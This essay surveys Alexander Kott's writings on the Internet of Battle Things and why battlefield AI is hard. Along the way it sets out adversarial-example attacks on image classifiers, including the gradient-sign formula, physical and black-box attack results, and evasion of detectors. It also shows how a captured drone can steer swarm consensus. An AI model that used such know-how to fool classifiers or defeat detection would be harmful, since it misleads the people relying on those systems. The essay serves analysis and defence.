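# Alexander Kott on why machine intelligence is hard on the battlefield

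## Who Kott is and what he claimed about battle things

Alexander Kott is an artificial intelligence researcher and a former chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory. Between 2016 and 2019 he published four short texts, three of them with co-authors, on a future battlefield crowded with networked and partly intelligent machines. He and his co-authors called the network of these machines and the people who work with them the Internet of Battle Things (IoBT), after the civilian Internet of Things, the household and industrial devices that exchange data online. A battle thing is any device or program on the battlefield that senses, computes, communicates or acts, from a small sensor to a vehicle. Kott expected battle things to be everywhere within a generation. He held that the AI of the time could not run them, and much of his writing about them explains why.

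Kott took up AI in the mid-1980s, according to GovCIO Media's *AI Not Magic Pixie Dust*. He earned a doctorate in mechanical engineering at the University of Pittsburgh in 1989 with research on AI methods for inventing complex systems. From 2003 to 2008 he managed programs at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range military research. He then headed the Army laboratory's Network Science Division from 2009 to 2016 and became chief scientist in 2017. In March 2020 he also became the Army's lead scientist for cyber resilience, the ability to complete a mission while an enemy attacks the computers it depends on, according to the U.S. Army's *Army selects senior research scientist for cyber resiliency* (2020). He was no longer chief scientist by 2023, when Scott Schoenfeld took the job, according to the U.S. Army's *DEVCOM ARL Chief Scientist celebrates 30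 years of service on retirement* (2025).

### The four texts

The idea is a little older than its name. At a workshop on the ground battlefield of 2050, Kott, Alberts and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing the Tactical Ground Battlefield in the Year 2050*, concluded that managing teams and swarms of robots would be a critical challenge. In November 2015 the laboratory held a two-day planning meeting with military experts and scientists from universities and industry. Kott, Swami and West (2016) turned the suggestions from that meeting into a research agenda in *The Internet of Battle Things*, published in the magazine *Computer*. A free version appeared online in 2017.

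Kott and his co-authors examined how to keep the network running, get useful information out of it, and protect it from an enemy who would be inside it. They even doubted that standard information theory would apply. That theory relies on statistics taken across many comparable runs of a process, which works only if the process is ergodic, meaning that those statistics also describe any single run over time. They expected a network this complex to produce events that one could judge only from a single history.

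A year later, Kott and David Alberts, of the Institute for Defense Analyses, wrote *How do you Command an Army of Intelligent Things?* (2017). The paper examines command and control, or C2, the military term for setting goals, assigning roles and adjusting action as events unfold. For each function, they asked where humans would do better and where machines would.

Kott was the sole author of the 2018 symposium paper, *Challenges and Characteristics of Intelligent Autonomy for Internet of Battle Things* (Kott, 2018). In it he moved from the network to the intelligence that each machine in it would need, and gave his fullest account of what machine learning lacked. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which a program adjusts itself to fit examples, whereas an older kind of program follows rules written by a person. Machine learning had produced nearly all of the decade's celebrated advances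 in AI, but Kott thought it needed further major advances "to become relevant to the real battlefield."

*Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield* (Kott and Stump, 2019) is a book chapter that expands the 2018 paper and reuses much of its wording. Kott and Ethan Stump, a colleague at the laboratory, added material on perception, physical robots and coordination among many machines, and these parts are more hopeful than the text around them. The 2018 paper mostly lists needs, while in the new parts Kott and Stump point to research that might meet them. One example is domain adaptation, which means adapting a model trained in calm surroundings to unfamiliar ones. Another is meta-learning, which means training a system to pick up new tasks quickly. They also suggest that robots learn how objects and fluids behave through trial and observation, much as a child does, so that a damaged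 machine could relearn how to move.

The four texts are position papers. None reports an experiment, and they rest on other people's research and on Kott's judgment. Kott had some practical experience with the subject. The 2018 paper cites an "experimental exploration" of AI on the battlefield that he published with two co-authors in 2002. Each text carries a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own and not their employers', so they are not Army policy, despite Kott's position.

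### A battlefield full of things

Kott and colleagues argued for building an IoBT because machines are more useful when they are intelligent and can exchange data with each other. They saw no reason why this should be less true of weapons than of thermostats. Kott thought most battle things would resemble equipment that armies already had, such as unattended ground sensors, guided missiles and drones. Robots would range from insect-sized sensors to vehicles that carry troops and supplies. Many would only watch and listen, while others would attack or defend, as systems that intercept missiles aimed at a tank do.

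The autonomy of battle things, meaning their ability to carry out highly variable tasks with limited human supervision, would depend on their role. A ground sensor might be fully autonomous. Munitions would have no autonomy, because Kott wrote that human soldiers would control them. But he said he was assuming that all sides would comply with a ban on offensive weapons "beyond meaningful human control," and he added that nobody could predict what other countries would decide.

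Kott's battle things include programs with no physical body. He expected these to patrol the computers on board sensors and vehicles, look for enemy malware and destroy or disable it. He argued that they must work autonomously because analysts at a central office lose their link to the computer during jamming or radio silence, and soldiers nearby have neither the skill nor the time to defend it. Such a program would have to hide from malware built to find and delete it, and keep learning as that malware changes. It would often have to delete or quarantine software with no human in contact. Kott conceded that it might break the computer it was defending, but argued that an army has to weigh this risk against the deaths that an unchecked attack could cause. To contain the danger, he limited the program's destructive actions to the computer it runs on. By his account, no such program existed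 in 2018, though researchers were working on the idea.

The most quoted number in this work is a million things per square kilometer. It comes from the November 2015 meeting, where participants considered a brigade (several thousand soldiers) fighting in a megacity and using the civilian devices around it. They called this density a reasonable "target for exploration," meaning a scale for researchers to design for. By 2018 Kott was describing the same figure as a reasonable expectation, and the 2019 chapter says "millions," though nobody had counted anything in between. Still, the figure is not absurd. It amounts to one device per square meter, and 200 apartment buildings with 5,000 connected devices each (Kott speaks of thousands) would supply the million. Nearly all of these devices would belong to civilians, so the number describes an army's surroundings much more than its own equipment.

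So many devices would produce far more data than anyone could read. Kott and colleagues expected the tightest limit to be what they called cognitive bandwidth, the amount of information a human can take in and use in a given time, rather than the capacity of the radio links. Participants at the meeting conjectured that the network would have to condense its raw data by a factor of around a quadrillion, equivalent to reducing a petabyte to a single character. Kott and colleagues proposed layers of software "brokers" that would filter and combine data before passing it upward, starting on the sensors themselves. They also saw benefits in having so many devices, because an army can discard any that it suspects the enemy has tampered with, and dense message traffic makes it harder for an eavesdropper to work out who commands whom.

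The 2016 article predicts that the IoBT will become "a dominant presence in warfare" in 20 to 30 years, or between about 2036 and 2046. Forecasts that far ahead have a poor reputation, which Kott and Perconti tested in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018). They collected 81 predictions about the military technology of 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including a novel. Ten senior Army scientists scored the predictions from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76. Predictions about sensing, cyber warfare and command systems scored higher (0.87) than those about vehicles, protection and weapons effects (0.65).

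This gives Kott's own forecast some, but limited, support, since the IoBT mostly involves sensing and processing information. Kott and Perconti counted a prediction as true once a working system anywhere in the world had passed its tests, gone on sale, or entered even experimental use. They did not consider how widely armies had adopted it, because adoption depends on politics and on whether a war breaks out. Kott's forecast of a "dominant presence" is a claim about adoption, which their method deliberately excluded.

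Ten years into the forecast, the machines have arrived faster than the network that would connect them. AP reported that, according to Ukraine's president, land drones supported more than 20,000 missions in three months of 2026. Ukrainian forces also use AI to fly drones at targets and help plan operations, but a senior Ukrainian official expects such systems to merge into unified networks only in the coming years, according to Hunder's *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare*.

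### The argument that AI must advance

Kott does not number his premises, but the 2018 paper and the 2019 chapter support this reconstruction:

1. The enemy is strategic. A battlefield is an adversarial environment, which an intelligent opponent makes dangerous on purpose. He shoots at the machines, jams their links, plants malware on them and feeds them false data.
2. The world is complex. Each machine will meet huge numbers of unfamiliar devices and people, friendly, hostile and neutral, whose behavior no programmer can specify beforehand.
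3. Resources are scarce. There are few good examples to learn from. Computing has to happen on edge devices, the computers at the front such as sensors, hand-held radios and small robots, which run on little power.
4. Humans must stay involved. Soldiers set the goals and decide on the use of destructive force, and they do so under extreme stress, beside machines whose reasoning they cannot follow and which are poor at anticipating human intentions.
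5. Therefore AI has to advance a great deal before it can do what the battlefield will demand of it.

Kott ranks the enemy above every other difficulty on this list. Unlike a rockslide, an enemy adapts when a robot learns to avoid it. The enemy also makes the other difficulties worse by taking away the usual civilian remedies. A company that is short of data can collect more, but on the battlefield the enemy may have planted some of the new data. A phone with a weak processor can send demanding computations to a data center, but a battlefield device can't do this when the enemy jams its radio. A civilian system can refer a decision it can't handle to a person, but on the battlefield the link may be down or the person may be under fire.

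MeriTalk's *Army Chief Scientist Details Combat AI Considerations* reports a talk in which Kott contrasted combat with the conditions self-driving cars are built for. The cars' vision systems, he said, "are optimized for a very orderly world" of marked highways, streets and rules, and combat has no such order.

The argument is weak in the step from its four premises to its conclusion. The premises describe war, but the conclusion also depends on a claim about AI, that the systems of 2018 could not cope with such conditions. Kott supports this claim with little more than the word "clearly" and a few references to research on fooling trained models. Most specialists at the time would probably have agreed with him, but better AI could make the conclusion obsolete even if all four premises stay true. The premise about humans also partly reflects a choice. An army that let its munitions select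 their own targets would avoid some of the problems of working with people, but it would create moral and legal problems that Kott leaves out by assuming a ban.

### Later statements and rival views

Kott has spoken on the subject since 2019, and the published accounts of those talks don't show him revising his case. In March 2020 he was a guest on an Army podcast, The Convergence, in the episode *6. Intelligent Battlefield of the Future with Dr. Alexander Kott* (2020). He described a battlefield with several "intelligent species," including humans, and observed that humans have a poor record of living with other species or with each other. According to the program notes, he also argued that an army can hide in the complexity of all these devices, an advantage he emphasized more than the 2016 article had. In April 2026, by then the laboratory's former chief scientist, he gave an online talk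 to an Army audience on preparing for "black swan" technologies, meaning disruptive ones that few people see coming. Small Wars Journal's notice of the talk, *Army Mad Scientist Laboratory Launches New Virtual Speaker Series* (2026), does not mention battle things.

Kott was skeptical of AI as vendors sold it. At a government technology forum, he warned that overselling it could cause another "AI winter," a collapse of funding and interest, and told officials that a successful product contains "an ounce of AI inspiration and tons of conventional IT perspiration," GovCIO Media reported.

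Two views compete with Kott's. One is that commercial AI and cloud computing will largely carry over to the battlefield, so the military's main task is to adopt them quickly. The Army has moved some way toward this view with Next Generation Command and Control, a priority program that the U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* describes as meant to exploit rapid progress in commercial technology. But the Army also warns in *Delivering war-winning capabilities through Army research, industry collaboration* that industry's products may not perform adequately in the conditions soldiers face, which is close to Kott's complaint.

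The other view is that brittle machines, which work well in familiar conditions but fail suddenly outside them, should not be trusted in combat at all. War Room (2025), an Army War College publication, raises the milder question of how far armies should rely on AI in combat and at what risk.

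## Learning from scarce data while an enemy deceives

Whether commercial AI will work on the battlefield depends largely on data. Kott thought an army at war could not count on gathering plenty of data, paying people to label it, or having next month's data look much like last month's, as a company usually can.

### Small, dirty and out of date

Kott and Stump contrasted the battlefield with ImageNet, the collection of labeled photographs behind the rise of deep learning. (Deep learning trains neural networks, programs with many layers of adjustable numbers called weights.) ImageNet sorts its pictures into 1,000 classes, and each picture has one main subject. A robot in the field records something more like unlabeled video of a ruined street, where rubble fills most of the picture and objects hide one another. Some samples are also misleading, because a robot may choose an unsuitable action,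 succeed by luck, and learn to repeat it.

In an interview for AFCEA's *AI Will Reboot the Army's Battlefield*, Kott summed up the problem as "dinky, dirty, dynamic, deceptive data." By dinky he meant a few dozen or a few hundred examples, when machine learning typically used millions. Dirty data are full of noise and mistakes. Dynamic data go out of date because the enemy keeps changing equipment and methods, which is one reason usable datasets stay small. Deceptive data come from an enemy who tries to corrupt what the sensors record.

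An army can ease the first three problems with money and engineering, by collecting more data, cleaning it and updating its models faster. Deception is different because the enemy responds to each improvement. AI that can learn from a few examples may therefore still fail when an enemy chooses some of them, and the later evidence on these two abilities differs.

### Orderly roads and rubble

In his Army magazine article *The artificial becomes real*, Kott (2018) put worldwide commercial investment in AI at $20 billion to $50 billion a year. The Army's research spending on AI and autonomy was two to three orders of magnitude lower, which works out to between $20 million and $500 million. He then asked why the Army should do its own research when it could wait for industry's results.

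Kott answered that industry was solving other problems, such as driving on orderly roads, while the Army had to prepare for "unstructured, unstable, chaotic, rubble-filled urban combat." Commercial learning methods also relied on large, accurate data sets and plenty of time for training. Kott did not reject commercial technology, and Army researchers were already using commercial robots, Nvidia processors and Google's TensorFlow software, adapting them where necessary.

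Kott's favorite example was driving. In September 2018 he told a conference audience to take every worry about self-driving cars and "multiply it by orders of magnitude," Defense News (2018) reported. He told AFCEA that soldiers steering a robot remotely over difficult ground could manage only a few kilometers per hour, while the Army needed tens of kilometers per hour across craters, trenches and fallen trees. The vehicle would also have to right itself after overturning, stay out of the line of fire, and anticipate hidden pits and booby traps. The Army's recent demonstration was more modest, with driverless supply trucks following a human-driven truck along narrow forest roads.

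Kott's list mixes ordinary rough terrain with obstacles set by an enemy. A fallen tree does not adapt to the vehicle, so a machine should learn to cope with it after enough practice on rough ground. The Army laboratory was already working on small robots that learned while driving whether the ground was wet or sandy and adjusted their tracks. Mining and farming also give industry some reason to pay for off-road driving. But an enemy who hides a pit can dig the next one somewhere else. Only the enemy's obstacles support Kott's view that war differs in kind from civilian life.

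### Ways to learn from fewer examples

Kott and Stump pointed out that deep learning needs so much data partly because each example changes the model only slightly. The remedies they named, and those Kott named separately, either reduce what the model still has to learn or get more out of each example.

Domain adaptation reuses what a network has already learned. A network trained on millions of ordinary photographs has weights that respond to edges, textures and wheels. Engineers can keep most of those weights fixed and retrain a small part of the network for its new surroundings. ResNet-50, a common image network, has more than 20 million weights, but its last layer needs only about 20,000 to sort images into ten classes. A few hundred examples are much more useful for training that layer than for training the whole network.

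Meta-learning replaces one large training task with many small ones. In each task, the program adjusts its weights using a few examples and is then tested on new ones. The training procedure uses the test results to improve the program's starting weights for the next task. After enough practice, the program may need only a single learning step for a new task that resembles the old ones.

Human feedback helps a machine that learns by trial and error. Such a machine may get no signal of success or failure until the end of a long sequence of actions, and it then needs many repetitions to learn which actions mattered. A person who approves or rejects individual actions supplies that information immediately. Kott told AFCEA that this could cut the number of examples "by many orders of magnitude." At a panel discussion in Washington, published as Hudson Institute's *The Future of Warfare* (2019),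 he said that machines could sometimes learn reasonably well from a single human demonstration. He declined to predict when any of this would be practical.

Learning from fewer examples makes deception easier. An enemy who plants ten false examples among a million corrupts 0.001 percent of the data. If the army has only fifty examples, ten false ones are a fifth of the data, and a method designed to learn a lot from each example will also learn a lot from the false ones.

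### Fooling a trained model

An enemy can also leave the training data alone and attack the finished model. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a trained model misreads it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the simplest recipe, the gradient-sign formula:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image as a list of pixel values, y is its correct label, θ is the model's weights, and J measures how wrong the model's answer is. The gradient, ∇ₓJ, shows whether making each pixel brighter or darker would increase the error. The sign function keeps only that direction, and ε sets the size of the change. The attacker moves every pixel up or down by the same small amount, in whichever direction increases the error. Training uses much the same calculation, but changes the weights to reduce the error.

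Goodfellow and his co-authors thought such small changes worked because a network behaves roughly like a weighted sum of its inputs. If an image has n values, the average weight has size m, and each value changes by ε in the direction that raises the sum, the sum rises by εmn. A color image 224 pixels square has 150,528 values. With ε at 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, the total comes to more than 1,000 times the average weight. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) cast doubt on this explanation by finding that the slope of a network's response changes many times between an image and its altered version.

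The recipe works regardless of the explanation. With a much larger ε of 0.25, it made one network misread 89.4 percent of images of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. Adversarial training, which adds altered images to the training data, cut the error rate to 17.9 percent. Training with random noise hardly helped.

Kott and Stump cited four studies to show how this curiosity had become a threat. Ananthram Swami, who wrote the 2016 battle things article with Kott, co-authored two of them. The earliest was *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), in which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the network's design and weights. They calculated how strongly each pixel in an image of a digit influenced each possible answer, then changed the most useful pixels until the network classified the image as whichever digit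 they had chosen. They succeeded 97.10 percent of the time and changed an average of 4.02 percent of the pixels, or about 32 of 784.

An enemy can seldom edit the pixels inside a sensor, so Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, printed altered images, photographed them with a phone and gave the photographs to an image classifier. In one test on 102 randomly chosen images, the classifier correctly identified 79.8 percent of the clean photographs and 36.4 percent of the altered ones. Subtler alterations often stopped working once photographed. With one method, the classifier got 1.0 percent of the digital files right but 60.0 percent of the photographed prints. The researchers worked indoors with the camera pointing almost straight at the page. Dust, distance and movement would probably spoil more attacks in the field, but an enemy there has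 less need to be subtle.

In the third study, *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, Jha and colleagues attacked a digit reader without inside knowledge of it. The model was hosted by MetaMind, an online service that returned only the model's answers. They drew 100 digits by hand, collected the service's answers, and trained an imitation network on them. They used the imitation to generate more informative images, sent those to the service, and repeated the process until they had 6,400 examples. The imitation read only 67 percent of digits correctly, yet images designed to fool it also fooled MetaMind's model 78.72 percent of the time. Starting instead from 150 standard test images raised the figure to 84.24 percent. Similar attacks fooled models hosted by Amazon and Google 96.19 and 88.94 percent of the time, respectively.

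These were models the researchers had trained through the companies' services. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) pointed out that the Google service was not the company's ready-made vision product. An enemy would also struggle to send thousands of test images to an army's sensor unless he captured one.

The fourth study, Carlini and Wagner's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), bears most directly on Kott's argument about an enemy who adapts. It tested ten methods for detecting altered images. One method added a class for altered images to a classifier of the ten digits. It caught 98.5 percent of attacks by someone unaware of it but none by an attacker who knew about it, and that attacker had to make his alterations only about 10 percent larger. All ten methods failed against an attacker who targeted them. A defense can therefore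 perform very well in tests simply because the enemy has not studied it yet.

The four studies support Kott's judgment that the image classifiers of the time were easy to deceive. However, none involved corrupting a model while it was learning, which Kott also feared, and none used military sensors.

### Hiding inside a normal pattern

Military deception is much older than machine learning and needs no access to a model. Kott and colleagues described a common form in which the enemy repeats a harmless routine until the other side has learned it as normal, then hides an attack inside it. A truck might drive past a sensor at the same hour every night, then one night carry troops. Software that looks for unusual events reports nothing, because the trip matches what it has learned. Kott and colleagues concluded that effective deception can defeat any measure of normality, and worried that the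 enemy might change faster than the software could learn.

They also replied that "lying consistently is difficult," and harder still when the sensors are numerous and varied. This reply depends heavily on the sensors being independent. Suppose the enemy can fool any one sensor with probability 0.2. If ten sensors fail independently, he fools all ten with probability 0.2¹⁰, or about once in ten million cases. If any decoy that fools one sensor fools them all, the probability is still 0.2. Real sensors fall somewhere in between. Even if a decoy fools all ten in only one case out of a hundred, the enemy succeeds about 100,000 times as often as he would if the sensors failed independently.

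The figure of one in ten million also assumes that the army acts whenever a single sensor disagrees with the rest. If each sensor gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time, a group of ten will produce at least one in 40 percent of cases, and soldiers will soon ignore the alarms. An army that follows the majority instead can be wrong when the enemy fools six or more of the ten, which happens about six times in a thousand even if each sensor is fooled independently.

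Sensors that differ only in their software are unlikely to fail independently. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) found that inputs altered to fool one kind of model often fool quite different kinds, so ten cameras running ten different programs may all make the same mistake. Sensors that measure different things give better protection. A plywood tank may fool a camera, but it gives off no engine heat or noise, so the enemy has to add a heater and a loudspeaker and keep them consistent. The reply is sound for a mixture of cameras, heat sensors and microphones, but weak for a large number of similar cameras. At the Hudson event, Kott himself preferred varied equipment to a "monoculture," though his example was malware.

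The army can also deceive. Kott and colleagues suggested sending false information through some of its own devices to mislead eavesdroppers, and building decoy networks to trap intruders. By 2019 Kott expected AI to create more opportunities both to deceive and to expose deception, but he did not say which side would gain more.

### What civilian research has solved

William Schneider Jr., a member of the Defense Science Board who chaired the Hudson panel, was more hopeful about civilian research. He noted that the Pentagon accounted for only a small fraction of the world's work on AI, and that everyone in the field was trying to get by with less data. Because researchers could test their ideas in software, he expected rapid progress and thought the "data mountain" would probably shrink. Colonel Jeff Kojac of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center added that developers were already training models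 on synthetic, or computer-generated, data. Kott's contrast between orderly roads and rubble leaves out civilian uses of AI that also face adversaries. Banks use AI against fraud and email providers use it against spam, and the fraudsters and spammers adapt.

Schneider was largely right about labeled data. CLIP, a model from 2021, learned to match images with text from a huge collection of both. It can sort pictures using descriptions such as "a photo of a truck," without any labeled examples for the task. An army with a few dozen examples can start from a model like this and is much better off than it was in 2018. The developer still has to gather a huge amount of data beforehand, and an army will benefit less when it needs to recognize something rare in public data, such as a new enemy vehicle in infrared. Still, reusing a broadly trained model is close to what Kott and Stump hoped for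 from domain adaptation, so CLIP supports their remedy as well as Schneider's forecast.

Progress against deception has been much slower. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, judged that after a decade of work neural networks were still nowhere near as robust as human vision. Natural photographs of cats vary in roughly 20 independent ways, but the images that a standard network confidently classifies as cats vary in about 3,060 of a possible 3,072. Those images fill almost the whole space of possible images, so a picture of a dog is always close to one the network will classify as a cat. CLIP had the same weakness, and the set of images it confidently matched to a string of random letters was about as large as the set it matched to a meaningful description. The version of CLIP they tested is much smaller than the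 commercial systems of 2026, so the result does not measure how easily an enemy could fool those systems.

Larger models and more training data improve resistance to attacks only gradually. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, attacked 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. A tenfold increase in data reduced the attacks' success by 3.2 percent on average. At that rate, going from the smallest data set to the largest, an increase of about 18,000 times, would cut the attacks' success by only about 13 percent. A tenfold increase in model size reduced it by 13.4 percent. Some models trained on carefully selected images resisted the attacks better than others trained on far more images.

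Adversarial training has achieved more, but with some loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 models trained this way with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color pictures in ten classes, the most robust model correctly classified 93.6 percent of unaltered pictures and 75.28 percent under attack. The best ordinary model got 99.5 percent of unaltered pictures right. A standard network that Salvatore and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 scored 94.78 percent on unaltered pictures and zero under attack. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the adversarially trained models averaged 73.12 percent on unaltered pictures and 46.69 percent under attack. These tests allow the attacker only tiny changes to each pixel, so they do not measure resistance to a plywood tank, which can differ from a real one in every pixel.

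So far, the evidence favors Schneider on scarce data and Kott on deception. A field trial could test performance under both conditions at once. The organizers would give a commercial model and a purpose-built military one the same fifty labeled examples of vehicles that neither had seen before. An opposing team with a fixed budget would hide the vehicles, build decoys and slip false examples in among the fifty. As in Carlini and Wagner's study, the team would start knowing nothing about the models' defenses and finish with full copies of them. Both sides could adapt between rounds. The organizers would count missed vehicles and false targets, and record how often different sensors failed together.

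If the commercial model recovered as quickly as the opposing team changed its tricks, Kott's case for separate military research would be much weaker, at least for recognizing targets. If the commercial model fell further behind each round while the military model kept working, he would be right. If both failed, the Army would do better to spend its money on more varied sensors than on either model.

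## Little power, jammed links and machines acting in groups

Kott thought an army could not count on reach-back, which means sending hard computations from the front to distant computers. A drone can't use a model that recognizes enemy vehicles, for example, if the model runs in a data center the drone can't reach. He therefore wanted the machines at the front to do this computing themselves.

Kott starts from the fact that most successful AI used enormous amounts of computing and electricity, while edge devices need small, light processors that use little power. Reach-back, or relying on distant computers, would get around this, but Kott called it "not a viable solution" because the enemy would interfere with the links. Each machine would therefore have to compute locally, and it would often have to act alone because jamming also cuts machines off from one another.

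Kott wrote that interference would "limit the opportunities" for reach-back. This premise is weaker than his conclusion, because a link that works some of the time is still worth having. But jamming can make reach-back use too much energy to be worthwhile, even if the link still works. The energy needed to send data is the transmitter's power multiplied by the sending time. A one-megabyte picture takes one second to send at 8 megabits per second, so a one-watt transmitter uses one joule. If jamming slows the link to 0.1 megabits per second, the same picture takes 80 seconds and 80 joules, enough to run a five-watt processor on the drone for 16 seconds. A long transmission also helps the enemy find the sender. Kott warned the Hudson Institute audience in May 2019 that "loud" long-range transmitters would attract artillery fire as soon as they switched on.

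Kott's argument about power is strong for sensors that must lie unattended for months, but weak for drones. The motors of a small quadcopter draw 100 watts or more, so adding a 10-watt processor shortens its flight by less than a tenth. A ground sensor with a 10-watt-hour battery could run that processor for only one hour. A simple detector drawing a thousandth of a watt could run on the same battery for more than a year, so designers often leave the detector running and wake the processor only when something happens.

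### Fog or cloud

At the Hudson event, Kott argued that long-range munitions could make a command post in the rear less secure than the front. He wanted to keep data in a "fog" of small pieces that many devices would keep passing around, so that the enemy could not easily collect them.

A well-designed fog of this kind could survive heavy losses. Suppose the enemy destroys 30 percent of the devices at random, and the fog holds a file cut into 100 pieces. With three copies of each piece on separate devices, each piece has a 97.3 percent chance of surviving, but the chance that all 100 survive is only about 6 percent. An error-correcting code does much better by turning the 100 pieces into 200 coded ones, any 100 of which are enough to rebuild the file. About 140 would survive, and the chance of fewer than 100 surviving is negligible.

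Radio traffic is the harder problem, because constantly passing data drains batteries and gives away positions. Kott told the same audience that silence might be more important than communication. He did not explain how a fog could be both quiet and constantly moving.

Colonel Kojac also wanted computing at the front, but for a different reason. He argued that training an algorithm takes huge amounts of data, and that one expected to adapt during the fight would still need "massive amounts of data" there, which only a cloud at the front could supply. He imagined a 23-year-old lieutenant about to call in fire on people around a corner. A small drone looks first, and algorithms running on the tactical cloud identify the people as noncombatants.

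Kojac's example of recognizing people in a video requires less computing than his argument does, because running a finished model takes far less computing than training one. Lindsey Sheppard of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another panelist, pointed out that phones used to send a picture of the owner's face to a server before unlocking, but newer ones did the whole job themselves. She also reminded the panel that power for servers is limited in a war zone.

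Kojac has a better case on retraining, though how much of it must happen at the front depends on how quickly the enemy changes. Engineers in the rear can retrain the model and send out new weights whenever a link is available, which is fast enough if new camouflage appears every few weeks but not if the enemy changes tricks within the hour. The data can be massive. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reported that the company Enabled Intelligence would train drone AI on 500,000 hours of video from the war. But a company can process footage like this far from any jammer.

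Schneider, the panel's chairman, agreed with Kott that reach-back was in danger, because Russia and perhaps China could cut undersea cables at the start of a war. Kott ended by predicting "a fairly complex mix" of reach-back, conventional clouds in the theater of war and decentralized ones at the edge. This stopped short of calling reach-back unviable, but he conceded less than it may seem, because his opening remarks had already allowed for other clouds. He added that a device cut off for 45 minutes would need to work out intelligently what it had missed.

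### Making models smaller

Kott and Stump proposed several ways to save power, starting with less precise arithmetic. Programs commonly store each weight in a network as a 32-bit number. Storing it in 8 bits leaves only 256 possible values, but if the weights lie between −1 and 1, those values are about 0.008 apart, so rounding changes a weight by at most about 0.004. The network then takes up a quarter of the memory, and the processor uses less energy to move and multiply the numbers. Kott and Stump also cited research on circuits that save power by making small errors when they add.

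Another way is to design a network with fewer weights. SqueezeNet, a 2016 network that they cited, matched the accuracy of the image network AlexNet with one-fiftieth of the weights, and its designers compressed it to less than half a megabyte.

Engineers can also build the calculation into a dedicated circuit. A general-purpose chip spends much of its energy fetching instructions and moving data, and a circuit made for one job avoids a lot of that. But nobody can rewire the circuit in the field, which makes it harder to meet Kott's demand that machines keep learning. Storing the weights in ordinary memory helps, because they can change while the circuit stays the same. However, retraining them on the device takes more memory and usually more numerical precision than running the finished network.

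These savings have since grown much larger. In 2025 Apple described a language model for its phones with about 3 billion weights, stored at roughly 2 bits each, or about 750 megabytes in total. Google's Gemma 3n, released the same year, handles text, images and sound in as little as 2 gigabytes of memory. Small devices are still short of power, but this limits them far less than it did in 2018. The most capable models still run in data centers, so a machine that loses its link can't use them.

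### Agreeing on a heading

For groups of machines, Kott and Stump took flocks of birds and schools of fish as their model. A swarm in this sense is a large group whose joint behavior arises from local rules and not from orders to each member. In one of the simplest rules, every machine repeatedly turns to the average of its own heading and its neighbors' headings. Li and Wang (2018), in *Multi-agent coordination using nearest-neighbor rules*, write it as:

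θᵢ(t+1) = [θᵢ(t) + Σⱼ θⱼ(t)] / [1 + nᵢ(t)]

Here θᵢ(t) is the heading of machine i at step t, the sum covers the neighbors within a fixed distance, and nᵢ(t) is the number of those neighbors. A machine heading 10 degrees whose two neighbors head 40 and 70 degrees turns to 40. (The formula treats headings as ordinary numbers, so it averages 350 and 10 degrees to 180, the opposite direction. Averaging arrows instead of numbers avoids this.)

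The machines can reach a common heading even if they are never all connected at once. *Coordination of Groups of Mobile Autonomous Agents Using Nearest Neighbor Rules* (Jadbabaie, Lin and Morse, 2003) divides time into consecutive periods of limited length. All the headings converge if the links that appear during each period, taken together, connect the whole group.

Suppose machines A, B and C head 0, 60 and 120 degrees, and jamming lets A talk to B only on odd steps and B to C only on even ones. On the first step A and B average their headings to 30 degrees, and on the second B and C average theirs to 75. The largest difference in the group has fallen from 120 degrees to 45, and it halves with every further step. Li and Wang later proved that the periods need no fixed limit, provided that, after any moment, the links still to come connect the whole group.

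So a swarm can tolerate a lot of intermittent jamming. But the proofs don't limit how long the machines may take to agree, and a drone approaching a hillside has little time. They also guarantee only that the machines will agree, not that the heading they agree on will be right.

An enemy can exploit this by capturing one machine and holding its heading fixed. Suppose ten machines are all in contact, with nine heading north and the captured one heading east. At each step the nine turn a tenth of the remaining way toward east, and after 22 steps they have turned more than 80 of the 90 degrees. The captured machine never turns toward their heading, so nothing pulls them back. Jadbabaie and colleagues had proved the same result to show that a group can follow a leader.

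With funding from an Army research program that Kott had pointed to, Saulnier, Zhou and colleagues (2022) studied a defense in *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* in which each machine drops the most extreme values it receives before averaging. If a machine at 10 degrees receives 8, 11, 12 and 90, it drops the 8 and the 90 and turns to 11. Plain averaging would have turned it to about 26.

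The defense works only if the network has enough links in the right places. To withstand one rogue machine, the network must meet a condition for every possible pair of non-overlapping groups within it. Either every machine in one of the groups has at least two neighbors outside that group, or the two groups together contain at least two machines that each have two or more neighbors outside their own group. *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (2025) notes that such a condition must hold at all times for the guarantee to apply, and that it is hard to check because the number of combinations grows so quickly with the size of the network.

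Saulnier and colleagues avoided the check by linking each robot to those in adjoining territories, an arrangement they proved can withstand one rogue. Adding links to the neighbors' neighbors raises this to two. But extra links can do harm if the designer underestimates the number of rogues. The team simulated 100 robots, two of them rogues, using a rule designed for only one rogue. The sparser network still settled on a safe value, while the denser one drifted to the value of a rogue.

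A robot that jamming leaves with very few neighbors may discard everything it hears, so the group can fail to agree even if the enemy has captured none of the robots. Kott and Stump praised swarms for holding together as neighbors come and go. Swarms that use plain averaging do this, but one captured machine can steer them.

### Dividing up the work at random

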